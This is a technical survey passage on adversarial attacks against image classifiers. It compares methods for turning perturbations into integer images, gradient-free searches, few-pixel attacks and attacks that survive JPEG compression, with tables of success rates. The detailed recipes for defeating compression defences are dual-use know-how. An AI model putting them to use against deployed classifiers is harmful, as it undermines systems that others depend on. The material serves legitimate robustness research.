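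That minimum is lower than the sphere model implies. On a 299 by 299 colour image, a step in a random direction would need a norm of about 0.22 before even one pixel value could be expected to change. A minimum of 0.1 can only help if a few entries of the gradient are far larger than the rest.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3. All the images are integer images, and *d* is measured in pixel levels.

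| Attack | Gradients | Success | Mean norm (0-to-1 scale) | *d* | Success with a norm of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 20 | 99% | 1.18 | 0.58 | 5% |
| DDN | 100 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.21 | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 20 | 100% | 0.35 | 0.17 | 96% |
| Boundary projection | 100 | 100% | 0.28 | 0.14 | 100% |

Boundary projection used a fifth as many gradients as DDN and needed 19% less distortion on average. The shares in the last column are almost equal at those two settings, so boundary projection's advantage is mainly that it makes smaller perturbations on images where both attacks succeed.

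The advantage also holds only under certain conditions. On an Inception-v3 with adversarial training, DDN with 100 gradients and boundary projection with 20 were nearly tied, at 0.34 and 0.35. On CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, DDN did better when both attacks used 100 gradients, with a mean norm of 0.21 against 0.30 and a success rate of 100% against 97%. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings of their own attack on separate validation images but ran DDN with its default settings.

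Rounding to integers increases the size of DDN's perturbations, as it does for boundary projection. On ImageNet with 100 gradients, DDN's mean perturbation norm is 0.43 with rounding and 0.28 without it.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only submit images and read the class probabilities cannot compute the model's gradient directly. Most attacks for this black-box setting estimate the gradient from many queries, then use it to adjust the image in floating-point values. Bu and colleagues instead search directly among integer images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels on ImageNet and 64 on MNIST.

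Their attack, called DFA for "derivative-free attack", gives each candidate a score. A candidate that fools the classifier scores zero. Otherwise its score is one minus the second-highest class probability or, if the attacker wants a particular class, one minus the probability of that class. Lower scores are better. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw five random integer perturbations within the limit and score them.
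2. Call the best two good and the other three bad.
3. Pick one of the good perturbations at random, and pick a few of its pixel values at random (ten on ImageNet).
4. For each of these values, narrow the permitted range so as to exclude some of the bad perturbations, and draw a new whole number from what is left.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, starting each time from the full range, until there are three new perturbations.
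6. Score these, keep the best five of all eight, and return to step 2.

Suppose the good perturbation changes a pixel value by +3 and the bad ones change it by +8, +6 and −5. Most of the bad changes are higher than +3, so the algorithm lowers the upper limit for this value to a random whole number between 3 and 6. If the new limit is 5, the next change lies between −10 and +5. Each comparison uses very little information and is often misleading, so the method needs many repetitions. On ImageNet, Bu and colleagues reduce the number of values by searching for a perturbation of 100 by 100 pixels and enlarging it to the size of the photograph.

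The table gives the results on 100 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3. Success means that the attack works as an integer image. The query counts are for untargeted attacks, and those for the rival tools are based on success with floating-point images instead.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% | 96% | 4,746 |
| GenAttack | 93% | 84% | 4,008 |
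| NES-PGD | 77% | 47% | 4,741 |
| AutoZOOM | 57% | 43% | 2,224 |
| Bandits | 12% | not available | 4,595 |
| ZOO | 5% | 5% | 85,368 |

Targeted attacks took DFA 12,740 queries on average. On MNIST it always succeeded, with 817 queries for untargeted attacks and 1,593 for targeted ones.

Because DFA never uses the network's structure, it also works on systems whose gradients are missing or misleading. The winning defence of the NIPS 2017 competition cleans images before classifying them. DFA fooled it on all 100 photographs with a limit of 32 levels. In a public MNIST challenge with an adversarially trained network, DFA succeeded on only 10.5% of 200 digits, exactly the ones on which the best white-box attack then listed had succeeded.

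An attack with access to gradients does not need this much searching. BIM, which takes whole-level steps along the signs of the gradient, reached 100% untargeted and 99% targeted success in the same ImageNet test. DFA also does not try to minimise the Euclidean distortion, since it stops at the first success within its limit. Its untargeted perturbations had an average norm of 8.33 on the 0-to-1 scale, a *d* of about 4.1. The λ method typically needed a *d* between 0.2 and 0.3, on other networks that were not adversarially trained.

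### Searching the corners of the box

With a limit of 10 levels, DFA has 21 options for each pixel value. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) reduces these to two, the full limit up or the full limit down. The possible combinations of these choices across the image are the corners of the box of permitted images. If the limit *k* is a whole number, every corner is an integer image, even where values have to stop at 0 or 255.

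A corner is fully described by the set *S* of pixel values that go up, with all the others going down. Let *F*(*S*) be the negative of the classification loss at that corner, so that the attacker wants *F* to be as large as possible. Moon and colleagues treat *F* as approximately submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. If *A* is a subset of *B* and *j* is a pixel value outside both, then

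$$F(A\cup\{j\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B\cup\{j\}) - F(B)$$

Moving a value up helps at least as much when few others have gone up as when many have.

Linearising the loss is a stronger assumption than diminishing returns. Switching value *j* from −*k* to +*k* then always raises *F* by −2*kg*ⱼ, regardless of the other values, so the two sides are equal. The attacker can measure each value once and add up the gains to find the best corner, which is the one FGSM selects. With diminishing returns, the gains can shrink. For example, one switch may lower the loss by 0.3 and another by 0.2, while both together lower it by 0.4. Adding the separate gains gives 0.5, which is too high. A search based on diminishing returns measures the second switch again after making the first and gets a gain of 0.1.

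Remeasuring every value's gain after each switch would take far too many queries. Because returns diminish, a value's gain can only shrink as more values go up. The search therefore sorts the values by their old gains and remeasures the top one. If its new gain is still larger than the next old gain, no other value can beat it. The search alternates between moving values up and moving them back down. To reduce the number of choices further, it first treats square blocks of pixels as single units and later splits them into smaller blocks.

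If *F* is never negative and has diminishing returns, a local search of this kind is guaranteed to reach about a third of the highest possible value, provided it also checks the opposite corner. For neural networks, diminishing returns hold only approximately. Two changes may each do nothing alone but together activate a part of the network that lowers the loss sharply. Making one then raises the gain from the other, so their old gains are too low and the shortcut can leave both near the bottom of the list.

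Corner search can therefore handle some interactions that the linearised loss misses, but it needs many more runs of the classifier. It is also unsuitable for minimising Euclidean distortion, because every pixel value moves by the full limit, apart from values stopped at the ends of the range. As a result, *d* is *k* and can never be below one level.

### Changing only a few pixels

Few-pixel attacks change a few pixels by a large amount and leave the rest alone. The main difficulty is choosing which pixels to change. The number of changed pixels jumps by one as soon as a pixel's value changes at all, so it has no useful gradient.

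JSMA always produces an integer image because it sets each value it selects to 0 or 255. Carlini and Wagner's method, which starts with all the pixels and eliminates the least useful ones, does not always produce one, so they round its output and repair it if necessary. For randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. On ImageNet, it changed 48 of the 89,401 pixels when any wrong class was acceptable, 410 for a random target, and 5,200 for the hardest target. The changes to the MNIST digits are visible, unlike most of those made by their Euclidean attack.

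A more recent attack, by Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) in *σ-zero*, replaces the count with a smooth formula that has a gradient. Each change δ contributes

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma}$$

to the total, where σ is a small constant. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.001, a change of one level counts as 0.015 and a change of 50 levels as 0.97. The attack follows the gradient of this sum together with that of a classification loss. After each step, it resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the classifier, which removes more changes, and falls when it does not.

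σ-zero selects which values to change without ranking all possible sets of them, but the changes are real numbers, so its output needs a final quantisation to become an integer image.

Rounding the output of a sparse attack to integers should have little effect, because the attack changes so few values. If it alters 48 colour pixels, at most 144 values can have fractions, and rounding moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 6 levels. For a perturbation spread over all 268,203 values, the maximum is 259. The changes to each pixel are also too large for rounding to remove. The rounded image can still fail to fool the classifier if the attack stops exactly at the decision boundary, but a greedy repair has only 144 altered values to adjust.

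### The methods side by side

| Method | Use of the gradient | Runs of the classifier | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned λ | ranks all values once, after the attack | up to about 20 | nearly the least distortion for the linearised loss; tests the final image |
| Greedy repair | guides single changes after rounding | grows with the number of changes | no general guarantee; tests the final image |
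| DMS | sets the rounding direction; second stage averages several gradients | one gradient, more if that fails | lowest linearised loss in the main step; no control of distortion |
| DDN | new direction at every step | one gradient per step | no guarantee of success; every image it tests is an integer image |
| Boundary projection | new direction at every step, keeps the linearised loss constant while distortion falls | one gradient per step | steps adjusted to the rounding; no guarantee of success |
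| DFA | none | thousands | stays within the limit on the largest change |
| Corner search | none | one per measured gain | a fraction of the optimum if returns truly diminish |
| σ-zero | chooses the values and their changes | one gradient per step | few changes, but needs a final quantisation |

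## Does the method extend to JPEG files and other costs?

The per-pixel method works with any number of options per value and with any distortion that is a sum of separate terms, squared or not. It also works on JPEG files, because they store whole numbers too. But each of these numbers controls a pattern across a whole block of pixels, so the smallest possible change is much larger, and the gradient has to predict the loss over a longer distance.

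### More than two options per value

The two-option rule that Bonnet and colleagues introduced in 2020 lets a pixel value move only to the whole numbers on either side of its attacked level. In their follow-up on detectability, Bonnet and colleagues allow any even number *m* of consecutive whole-number changes around *u*:

$$\lceil u_j\rceil - \tfrac{m}{2},\ \dots,\ \lceil u_j\rceil,\ \dots,\ \lceil u_j\rceil + \tfrac{m}{2} - 1$$

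With *u* = 0.4 and *m* = 4, the options are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The extra options matter most for large perturbations. If an attack has moved a pixel value by 3.4 levels, the two-option rule allows only a change of 3 or 4, even if the classifier hardly depends on that value. With eight options, the choices include 0, which restores the original value.

The squared distortion can also give way to any cost *w*ⱼ(*e*ⱼ) that depends on one pixel value at a time. After dropping the terms that are the same for every candidate, the problem is

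$$\min_{e}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[w_j(e_j) + \lambda g_j e_j\right]$$

The attacker works out the bracket for each of the *m* options and keeps the smallest. For a 224 by 224 colour image with four options per value, this takes 602,112 small sums, which is far less computation than running the classifier.

The shape of the cost determines how a pixel value moves as λ grows. With squared distortion, each further level adds more to the cost than the last, so the value moves away from the original one level at a time. If the cost is the absolute size of the change, every level adds the same amount, so the value stays at its original level until λ|*g*| exceeds 1 and then jumps to the end of its range. A cost of 1 for a change of any size also produces a single jump, which happens at a smaller λ when the range is wider.

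Some reasonable costs don't fit this form. *Smooth adversarial examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2020) describes perturbations that are smooth in flat areas of the image and may be noisy in textured ones. Smoothness depends on the differences between neighbouring pixels, so with a cost that measured it, the best choice for each pixel would again depend on the choices for its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues build the smoothing into the attack itself.

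### A formula for weighted squares

For one family of costs, the attacker doesn't need to compare the options at all. Suppose a change of ℓ levels costs ℓ²/σⱼ², where σⱼ² is a positive number chosen separately for each pixel value. The bracket for that value is

$$\frac{\ell^2}{\sigma_j^2} + \lambda g_j \ell$$

Its derivative with respect to ℓ is 2ℓ/σⱼ² + λ*g*ⱼ, which is zero at

$$\tilde{\ell}_j = -\frac{\lambda g_j\sigma_j^2}{2}$$

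This is usually a fraction. A parabola is symmetric around its lowest point, so the best whole number is the one nearest to that point, or the end of the permitted range if the nearest one lies outside it:

$$e_j = \min\left(\max\left(\left[-\frac{\lambda g_j\sigma_j^2}{2}\right],\ \lceil u_j\rceil - \frac m2\right),\ \lceil u_j\rceil + \frac m2 - 1\right)$$

The square brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number, with ties rounded up. For *m* = 2 and σⱼ² = 1, this is the two-option rule.

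The follow-up prints the formula without the minus sign because, one step earlier, it replaces the displacement ℓ − *u* from its own linearisation with *u* − ℓ. Code that used the printed formula would push every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, towards the correct class. The error is probably only in the text, since the attacks in the paper kept their success rates.

For example, if a pixel value has four options, with *u* = 0.4, *g* = −0.5 and σ² = 1, the lowest point is at λ/4. The value moves up one level at λ = 2, as under the two-option rule, and a second level at λ = 6. The second level needs three times the multiplier because it adds 3 units of squared distortion, while the first adds 1 for the same reduction in loss.

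The formula also gives a reason to keep *m* small. If the range is so wide that no value reaches its end, *u* drops out, and the method rounds a gradient step of length λ/2 (for σ² = 1) taken from the original image. The result then depends on the attack only through the gradient at the image it found. A narrow range keeps the result close to that image, where the gradient is most reliable.

### Cheap changes in noisy areas

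Bonnet and colleagues take their weights from steganography, the hiding of messages in images. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so a small change stands out, while in grass or gravel the pixel values already vary a great deal. The cost ℓ²/σⱼ², where σⱼ² estimates this natural variation, penalizes changes less in noisy areas than in smooth ones. For one-level changes, the attacker ranks pixel values by |*g*|σ² instead of by |*g*|. In the example above, the value first changes at λ = 0.5 if σ² = 4, and at λ = 8 if σ² = 0.25.

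The table shows how the weights affected PGD attacks on two EfficientNets, one trained normally and one trained with AdvProp. HILL is an empirical cost that is high in smooth areas, and the formula with σ² comes from MiPod.

| Cost | Options | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: mean norm | AdvProp: success | AdvProp: mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distortion | 2 | 88.0% | 84 | 71.8% | 112 |
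| HILL | 2 | 88.0% | 93 | 71.8% | 117 |
| HILL | 4 | 88.8% | 105 | 72.6% | 129 |
| MiPod | 2 | 87.9% | 100 | 71.8% | 124 |
| MiPod | 4 | 88.2% | 114 | 72.2% | 137 |

With two options, the success rates are practically identical, as expected, because all three methods produce the same image when λ is very large. With four options, that image can be further away, so a few more attacks succeed.

The Euclidean distortion rises because the attacker no longer minimises it. On the ordinary network with two options, it grew by 11% with HILL and 19% with MiPod. The paper has no run with squared distortion and four options, so the effect of extra options on Euclidean distortion alone is unknown. Texture-dependent costs generally make adversarial images harder for statistical detectors to spot.

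### What a JPEG file stores

All of this assumes the attacker saves the image in a lossless format such as PNG, which keeps every pixel value exactly. JPEG is lossy, and Shin and Song (2017) describe the steps of JPEG compression in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*.

The encoder first converts red, green and blue into a brightness channel Y ("luma") and two colour channels, Cb and Cr ("chroma"). Luma is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so the encoder halves the resolution of both chroma channels in each direction. A 224 by 224 image then has 50,176 luma values and 12,544 values in each chroma channel, for a total of 75,264, half as many as before.

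The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform. This rewrites the 64 values as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. The weights are the coefficients. For horizontal frequency *a* and vertical frequency *b*, both from 0 to 7, the pattern at position (*x*, *y*) is

$$B_{ab}(x,y) = \tfrac14\,\alpha(a)\,\alpha(b)\cos\frac{(2x+1)a\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)b\pi}{16}$$

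where α(0) is 1/√2 and α is 1 for every other frequency. (The appendix by Shin and Song prints 0 for the other frequencies, which would erase every pattern except the flat one.) Each pattern has a Euclidean norm of 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so a change in a coefficient has the same norm as the change it makes to the block.

So far the encoder has lost only some colour detail. It now divides each coefficient by an entry *Q* from a quantisation table, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. At quality 50, the luma entries run from 10 to 121 and are mostly larger for finer patterns. Quality 75 halves them and quality 25 doubles them. To show the picture, a decoder multiplies each stored number by *Q* and reverses the other steps.

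A small perturbation is unlikely to survive this. If the original photograph came from a quality-50 JPEG file and the attacker saves the result with the same table, every original coefficient is close to a multiple of its step. Only a shift of about half a step, which is at least 5 levels, then changes the stored number. The attacks on ResNet-50 in the follow-up had a *d* of about 0.21. In the sphere model, the resulting shift in a luma coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.14 of a level, so the encoder would round practically all of these coefficients back to their original stored values.

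### One decision per coefficient

The attacker can instead treat the stored numbers as the whole numbers to choose. A decoder turns them into pixels by multiplying and adding, so the chain rule gives their effect on the loss directly. Raising luma by one level raises red, green and blue by one level each. The gradient for a luma coefficient is therefore

$$\gamma_{ab} = \sum_{x,y} B_{ab}(x,y)\left(g^{R}_{xy} + g^{G}_{xy} + g^{B}_{xy}\right)$$

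where the sum runs over the 64 pixels of the block. This is the gradient per level of the coefficient. One unit of the stored number is *Q* levels, so its gradient is *Q*γ. For chroma, the colour weights are different, and each value covers four pixels. The attacker still needs only one backpropagation, because the rest is a fixed linear calculation on the pixel gradient.

If *c* is the coefficient in the original photograph and *z* the number to store, the squared distortion in luma is (*Qz* − *c*)². Adding λγ*Qz* and minimising as before gives

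$$\tilde z = \frac{c - \lambda\gamma/2}{Q}$$

which the attacker rounds and restricts to the permitted range. Each coefficient thus gets its own decision. The split is exact only if the attacker measures distortion in luma and chroma. In red, green and blue, it is no longer a sum of separate terms, because a luma change and a chroma change can both alter the same blue value.

For example, if a coefficient with a step of 10 was 30 in the original, the file stores a 3. Suppose the attack has raised it to 34, and γ is −0.002. Dividing 34 by the step gives 3.4, which plain rounding turns back into 3. Storing a 4 instead lowers the linearised loss by 0.02 and adds 100 to the squared distortion, so the choice switches from 3 to 4 at λ = 5,000.

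That single unit changes the luma block by a norm of 10 levels, an average of 1.25 levels on each of its 64 pixels. In red, green and blue together, the norm is 10√3, or about 17.3, whereas changing one pixel value by one level gives a norm of 1. The linearised loss therefore has to stay accurate over a step about 17 times as long, and its error generally grows with the length of the step.

The step length also limits how many changes the attacker can make within a given norm. The mean perturbation on ResNet-50 had a norm of 81, which allows about 6,600 one-level pixel changes. The table shows how many one-unit changes to luma coefficients fit within the same norm if they all use the smallest step.

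| JPEG quality | Smallest luma step | Norm of one change in red, green and blue | Changes within a norm of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 17.3 | 22 |
| 75 | 5 | 8.7 | 87 |
| 90 | 2 | 3.5 | 547 |
| 95 | 1 | 1.7 | 2,187 |

If the loss were equally sensitive in every direction, the 22 changes at quality 50 would lower it only about a seventeenth as much as the 6,600 pixel changes.

An attacker can perturb a photograph with less added distortion if it has never been a JPEG. Its coefficients can lie anywhere between two quantization steps, so the encoder has to round them anyway. With a step of 10, rounding a coefficient of 34.9 down to 30 gives a squared error of 24.01, and rounding it up to 40 gives 26.01. If rounding up is more harmful, the attacker can choose it and add only 2 units of squared distortion, instead of the 100 added by moving an already rounded coefficient by a full step.

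In their 2022 journal article, Bonnet and colleagues also quantise JPEG files, with little complexity, and claim to add no distortion, without making an exception for JPEG. This claim is easiest to believe for JPEG when the baseline is ordinary compression, because many coefficients can then be rounded up or down almost freely. It is much harder to believe for a photograph whose coefficients have already been rounded to the steps of a coarse quantisation table. They also report that the resulting files challenge defences that rely on a network's robustness to JPEG compression.

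The decoder also rounds each pixel value to a whole number and clips it to the range 0 to 255. In an overexposed sky, for example, where pixels are already at 255, clipping removes the bright half of any pattern the attacker adds. Different decoders can also produce slightly different pixels from the same file. The coefficient gradient doesn't account for these effects, so an attacker who searches for λ should save the file, decode it and run the classifier on the result.

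Some patterns are more useful than others. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, Sielmann (2023) perturbs the coefficients directly and compares the success rate with how different the image looks to a viewer. Medium frequencies were often the most efficient by this measure, most clearly when the defender also compressed the image. Limiting the changes to luma also helped. An attacker could use both findings by giving each coefficient its own weight in the additive cost.

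### A smooth substitute for rounding

Choosing the stored numbers works when the attacker delivers the JPEG file. But often someone else compresses the image later, such as a website that re-encodes every upload or a defender who compresses images to try to remove perturbations. The attacker's pixels then go through JPEG rounding before they reach the classifier. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives the attacker no usable gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which protects photographs against misuse in deepfakes, measured a gradient of exactly zero for every pixel through standard JPEG.

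The usual remedy is to replace the rounding with a function that has a slope. Shin and Song add the cube of the rounding error, [*x*] + (*x* − [*x*])³, which never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. *MetaCloak-JPEG* uses the straight-through method, which rounds exactly when computing the image but backpropagates as if there were no rounding. *TAFIM* (2021), which protects faces from manipulation, tests a sine curve. The table compares them for a coefficient that has already been divided by its step.

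| Version | Output at 3.4 | Slope at 3.4 | Slope at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rounding | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubic | 3.064 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Sine | 3.306 | 1.81 | 0 |
| Straight-through | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last column matters for photographs that were already JPEG files with the same quantization table. Almost all their coefficients are close to whole numbers, where the cubic and the sine are nearly as flat as true rounding. In *TAFIM*'s comparison, the sine did best and the straight slope did worse, but the test measured image quality in face protection, so it is weak evidence about fooling classifiers.

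*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) compares the cubic with a Fourier series whose accuracy depends on the number of terms. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) uses the cubic to compute the image as well as the gradient, so the attack optimises against a slightly inaccurate version of JPEG. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) describes how engineers use polynomial and tanh approximations to tune JPEG itself for neural networks.

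*Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) reviews the existing substitutes and introduces one that also covers details the others missed. The paper reports that the new substitute's output is closer to real JPEG than the previous best's by 3.47 decibels on average, and by up to 9.51 at strong compression. This reduces the squared error to less than half and to about a ninth, respectively. The paper also reports strong attack results. But a close imitation doesn't guarantee a good gradient, since true rounding is a perfect imitation and has no useful gradient.

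*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacks an image by changing the quantisation table, so that the image loses details the classifier needs. The table's steps start at 1, and the attack changes them by whole numbers according to the sign of the gradient. To compute that gradient, it replaces rounding with a smooth staircase function that becomes steeper during the attack, until it is almost true rounding. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled ResNet-50 98.55% of the time when entries could change by up to 20, and every time when the limit was 100.

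### An attack tuned to one quality setting

Shin and Song tested their cubic on a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They attacked with ten steps of iterative FGSM, changing each pixel value by at most three levels, and reduced all inputs to 8 bits before classification. The table shows how many photographs the network still classified correctly.

| Attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
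|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Ignores JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Built for quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Built for all four columns | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

Compression is a real obstacle to an attacker who ignores it, but it hardly hinders one who knows the quality setting. The attack built for quality 50 defeats compression at that setting nearly completely. Compared with the ordinary attack, it does much worse on uncompressed images and no better at quality 25. The rounding steps differ between settings, so coefficients that the attack pushed just past a threshold at one setting may not be past one at another. The combined attack averages the gradients for all four cases, giving more weight to those where the classifier still does well.

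The paper's headline result is a success rate "up to 691×" that of the baseline. This figure comes from attacks towards a specified class at JPEG quality 25 with a limit of seven levels, where the success rate rose from 0.1% to 69.1%. The multiple is so large because the baseline attack almost never worked in that setting.

An ensemble has to compute several gradients at every step. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, 2025) adds a JPEG substitute to an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's and searches for the best quality setting instead of using an ensemble. With a fixed setting, the attack succeeded on 66.4% of the images at quality 80 but only 13.1% at quality 70 and 11.5% at quality 90. At quality 90 it did worse than Carlini and Wagner's attack without a substitute, which succeeded on 22.1%. With the search,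 the success rate was between 64% and 67% at all three qualities, but the average distortion was 77% higher than with the fixed setting.

Both experiments show that JPEG is a weak defence against an attacker who models it. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) had already criticised defences that only adjust the compression rate, because they guarantee neither protection nor accuracy on ordinary images. Other compression methods may defend better. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) built strong white-box attacks against various compression models and found that models with realistic, high-fidelity reconstructions were substantially harder to attack.

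## Why does the gradient approximation go wrong?

The linearised loss is exact if the gradient is constant between the attacked image and the candidate integer image, which rarely happens in a neural network. Some of the resulting errors are harmless because the λ method also runs the classifier on its candidates, but others make the method change the wrong pixel values.

### The size of the error

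Write *x*ₐ = *x* + *u* for the attacked image, *g* for the gradient there, and *g*·*q* for the sum *g*₁*q*₁ + … + *g*ₙ*q*ₙ. The error of the prediction for a candidate *x*ₐ + *q* is then exactly

$$L(x_a+q)-L(x_a)-g\cdot q=\int_0^1\big[\nabla L(x_a+tq)-\nabla L(x_a)\big]\cdot q\;dt$$

The integral runs along the straight line from the attacked image at *t* = 0 to the candidate at *t* = 1 and adds up how much the gradient differs from its value at *t* = 0. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the absolute value of this error to measure how linear the loss is near an image.

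*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a paper on selecting useful input features, derives a bound from the same integral. Suppose the gradient changes by at most β for every level of distance. At a fraction *t* of the way it has changed by at most β*t*‖*q*‖, so

$$|\text{error}|\le\int_0^1\beta t\,\|q\|^2\,dt=\frac{\beta}{2}\|q\|^2$$

Doubling the displacement quadruples the bound. For a displacement with a norm of 80 levels, the bound is 3,200β, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires β to be below about 0.00003. The actual error is often much smaller, because the bound is for the worst case, in which the gradient changes as fast as β allows and always in the direction of *q*.

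### The four-value example with a curved loss

The example used to derive the λ rule had *u* = (0.4, −0.3, 0.7, −0.6), *g* = (−0.5, 0.4, −0.25, −0.2) and a loss of −0.1 at the attacked image. In that example, the linearised loss was assumed to be exact. If the true loss also contains the term 0.25‖*q*‖², the gradient changes by 0.5 per level in every direction, so β is 0.5 and the error equals the bound.

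| Final change | Squared distortion | ‖*q*‖² | Linearised loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.3 | −0.225 | 0.10 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.7 | −0.625 | −0.20 |
| (1, −1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1.3 | −0.875 | −0.55 |

An attacker who trusted the linearised loss would stop at the second row and submit an image that the classifier still labels correctly. A search that checks the true loss continues to the third row and finds an image that the classifier mislabels. Under the true loss, none of the four candidates with a squared distortion of 1 succeeds, so the smallest squared distortion that works is 2.

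### Where a network bends

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The rest of such a network consists mostly of weighted sums. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that the network's logits (the raw class scores) are therefore linear functions of the pixel values around any given image. The space of images divides into pieces, and a linear prediction of the logits is exact within a single piece.

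The error comes from crossing into another piece, where a ReLU switches on or off and the gradient jumps. If a straight path crosses at fractions *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and the gradient jumps by Δ*g*ₖ at crossing *k*, the integral becomes a sum:

$$\text{error}=\sum_k(1-t_k)\,\Delta g_k\cdot q$$

If a loss starts at 0.30 and falls by 0.08 per level, the linear prediction after four levels is −0.02. But if a ReLU switches after two levels and the slope becomes −0.03, the true loss is 0.08. The error of 0.10 is the change in slope, 0.05, times the two levels that remain after the switch. The same change in slope therefore causes a larger error near the start of the path than near the end.

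The gradient jumps at a crossing, so no finite β holds across it. The bound applies strictly only within a piece or to a network with smooth activation functions. Second derivatives at a single image don't reveal the crossings. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) illustrates this with a staircase function that steps up at 1 and again at 2. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, yet the function is not convex. In a ReLU network the slope jumps rather than the value, but a local measurement misses these jumps too.

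The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, adds curvature of its own. With two classes, let *z* be the true class's logit minus the rival's. The classification loss is then

$$L=p_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{rival}}=\tanh(z/2)$$

This is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. If *z* itself is linear in the pixel values, the error of the linearised loss is at most about 0.096 times the square of the change in *z*. If the logit gap changes by one unit, the error is less than 0.1. For a change of four units, the bound is about 1.5, which is a weak guarantee because the loss can vary by at most 2.

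### A loss that flattens

The S-curve levels off wherever the classifier is confident, an effect called saturation. Suppose the attacked image lies on the decision boundary, at *z* = 0, and the original is at *z* = 4. The slope at the boundary is 0.5 per unit of *z*, so the linearised loss gives 2 for the original image. The true value is 0.96, and the loss cannot exceed 1.

An attack that goes far past the boundary causes the opposite error. At *z* = −4 the loss is −0.96 and the slope has dropped to 0.035. The linear approximation from that point predicts a loss of −0.68 for the original image at *z* = 4, and so wrongly classes it as a successful attack.

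A loss built on log-probabilities avoids this, because log *p*_true − log *p*_rival is exactly *z*. The same holds with any number of classes, since softmax divides each class's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels in the difference. *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019) gives the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of each log-probability with respect to the logits. This Hessian is −diag(*p*) + *pp*ᵀ for every class, so the difference between two log-probabilities has a Hessian of zero.

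The log-probability of the true class is not enough on its own because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, it is "mostly flat in the class region". This loss is the negative of the cross-entropy used in training. They note that the difference of log-probabilities in Carlini and Wagner's attack does not have this problem. For a ReLU network, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives the cross-entropy gradient as *W*(*p* − *Y*), where *W* holds the gradients of the logits, *p* holds the predicted probabilities, and *Y* is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. As the classifier becomes certain of the true class, *p* approaches *Y* and the gradient approaches zero. *DLCFT* (2022), a paper on training networks on a sequence of tasks, shows that the second derivatives with respect to the logits also approach zero. Cross-entropy can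 therefore look almost perfectly linear at a confidently classified image because it is almost constant there, although it bends sharply closer to the boundary.

In 2020, Bonnet and colleagues used the difference of probabilities for quantisation, even when the attack before it had used log-probabilities. In their follow-up on detectability, they switched the quantisation to log-probabilities too.

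### Predicting back across the whole perturbation

For weak attacks, the useful candidates are close to the original image. If every change is smaller than one level, the original is itself the λ = 0 image. Its displacement from the perturbed image is −*u*, so the linearised loss has to predict the effect of removing the entire perturbation.

Moving pixel values to their low-loss option does not necessarily bring the candidate back towards the attacked image. When every change is smaller than one level, the squared displacement is

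$$\|q\|^2=\|u\|^2+\sum_{\text{moved}}\big(1-2|u_j|\big)$$

If a value's change was less than half a level, the rule puts it further from its attacked level by moving it a full level. In the example, moving the first two values raises ‖*q*‖² from 1.1 to 1.7, and then moving the third lowers it to 1.3.

The same happens on a larger scale. Suppose a float perturbation of a 224 by 224 colour image has a *d* of 0.2, and the rule moves 6,600 values whose changes averaged 0.4 of a level. Then ‖*u*‖² is about 6,020 and ‖*q*‖² is about 7,340. The attacked image, where the gradient is computed, is therefore 78 levels from the original and 86 from the quantised image that the attacker will submit.

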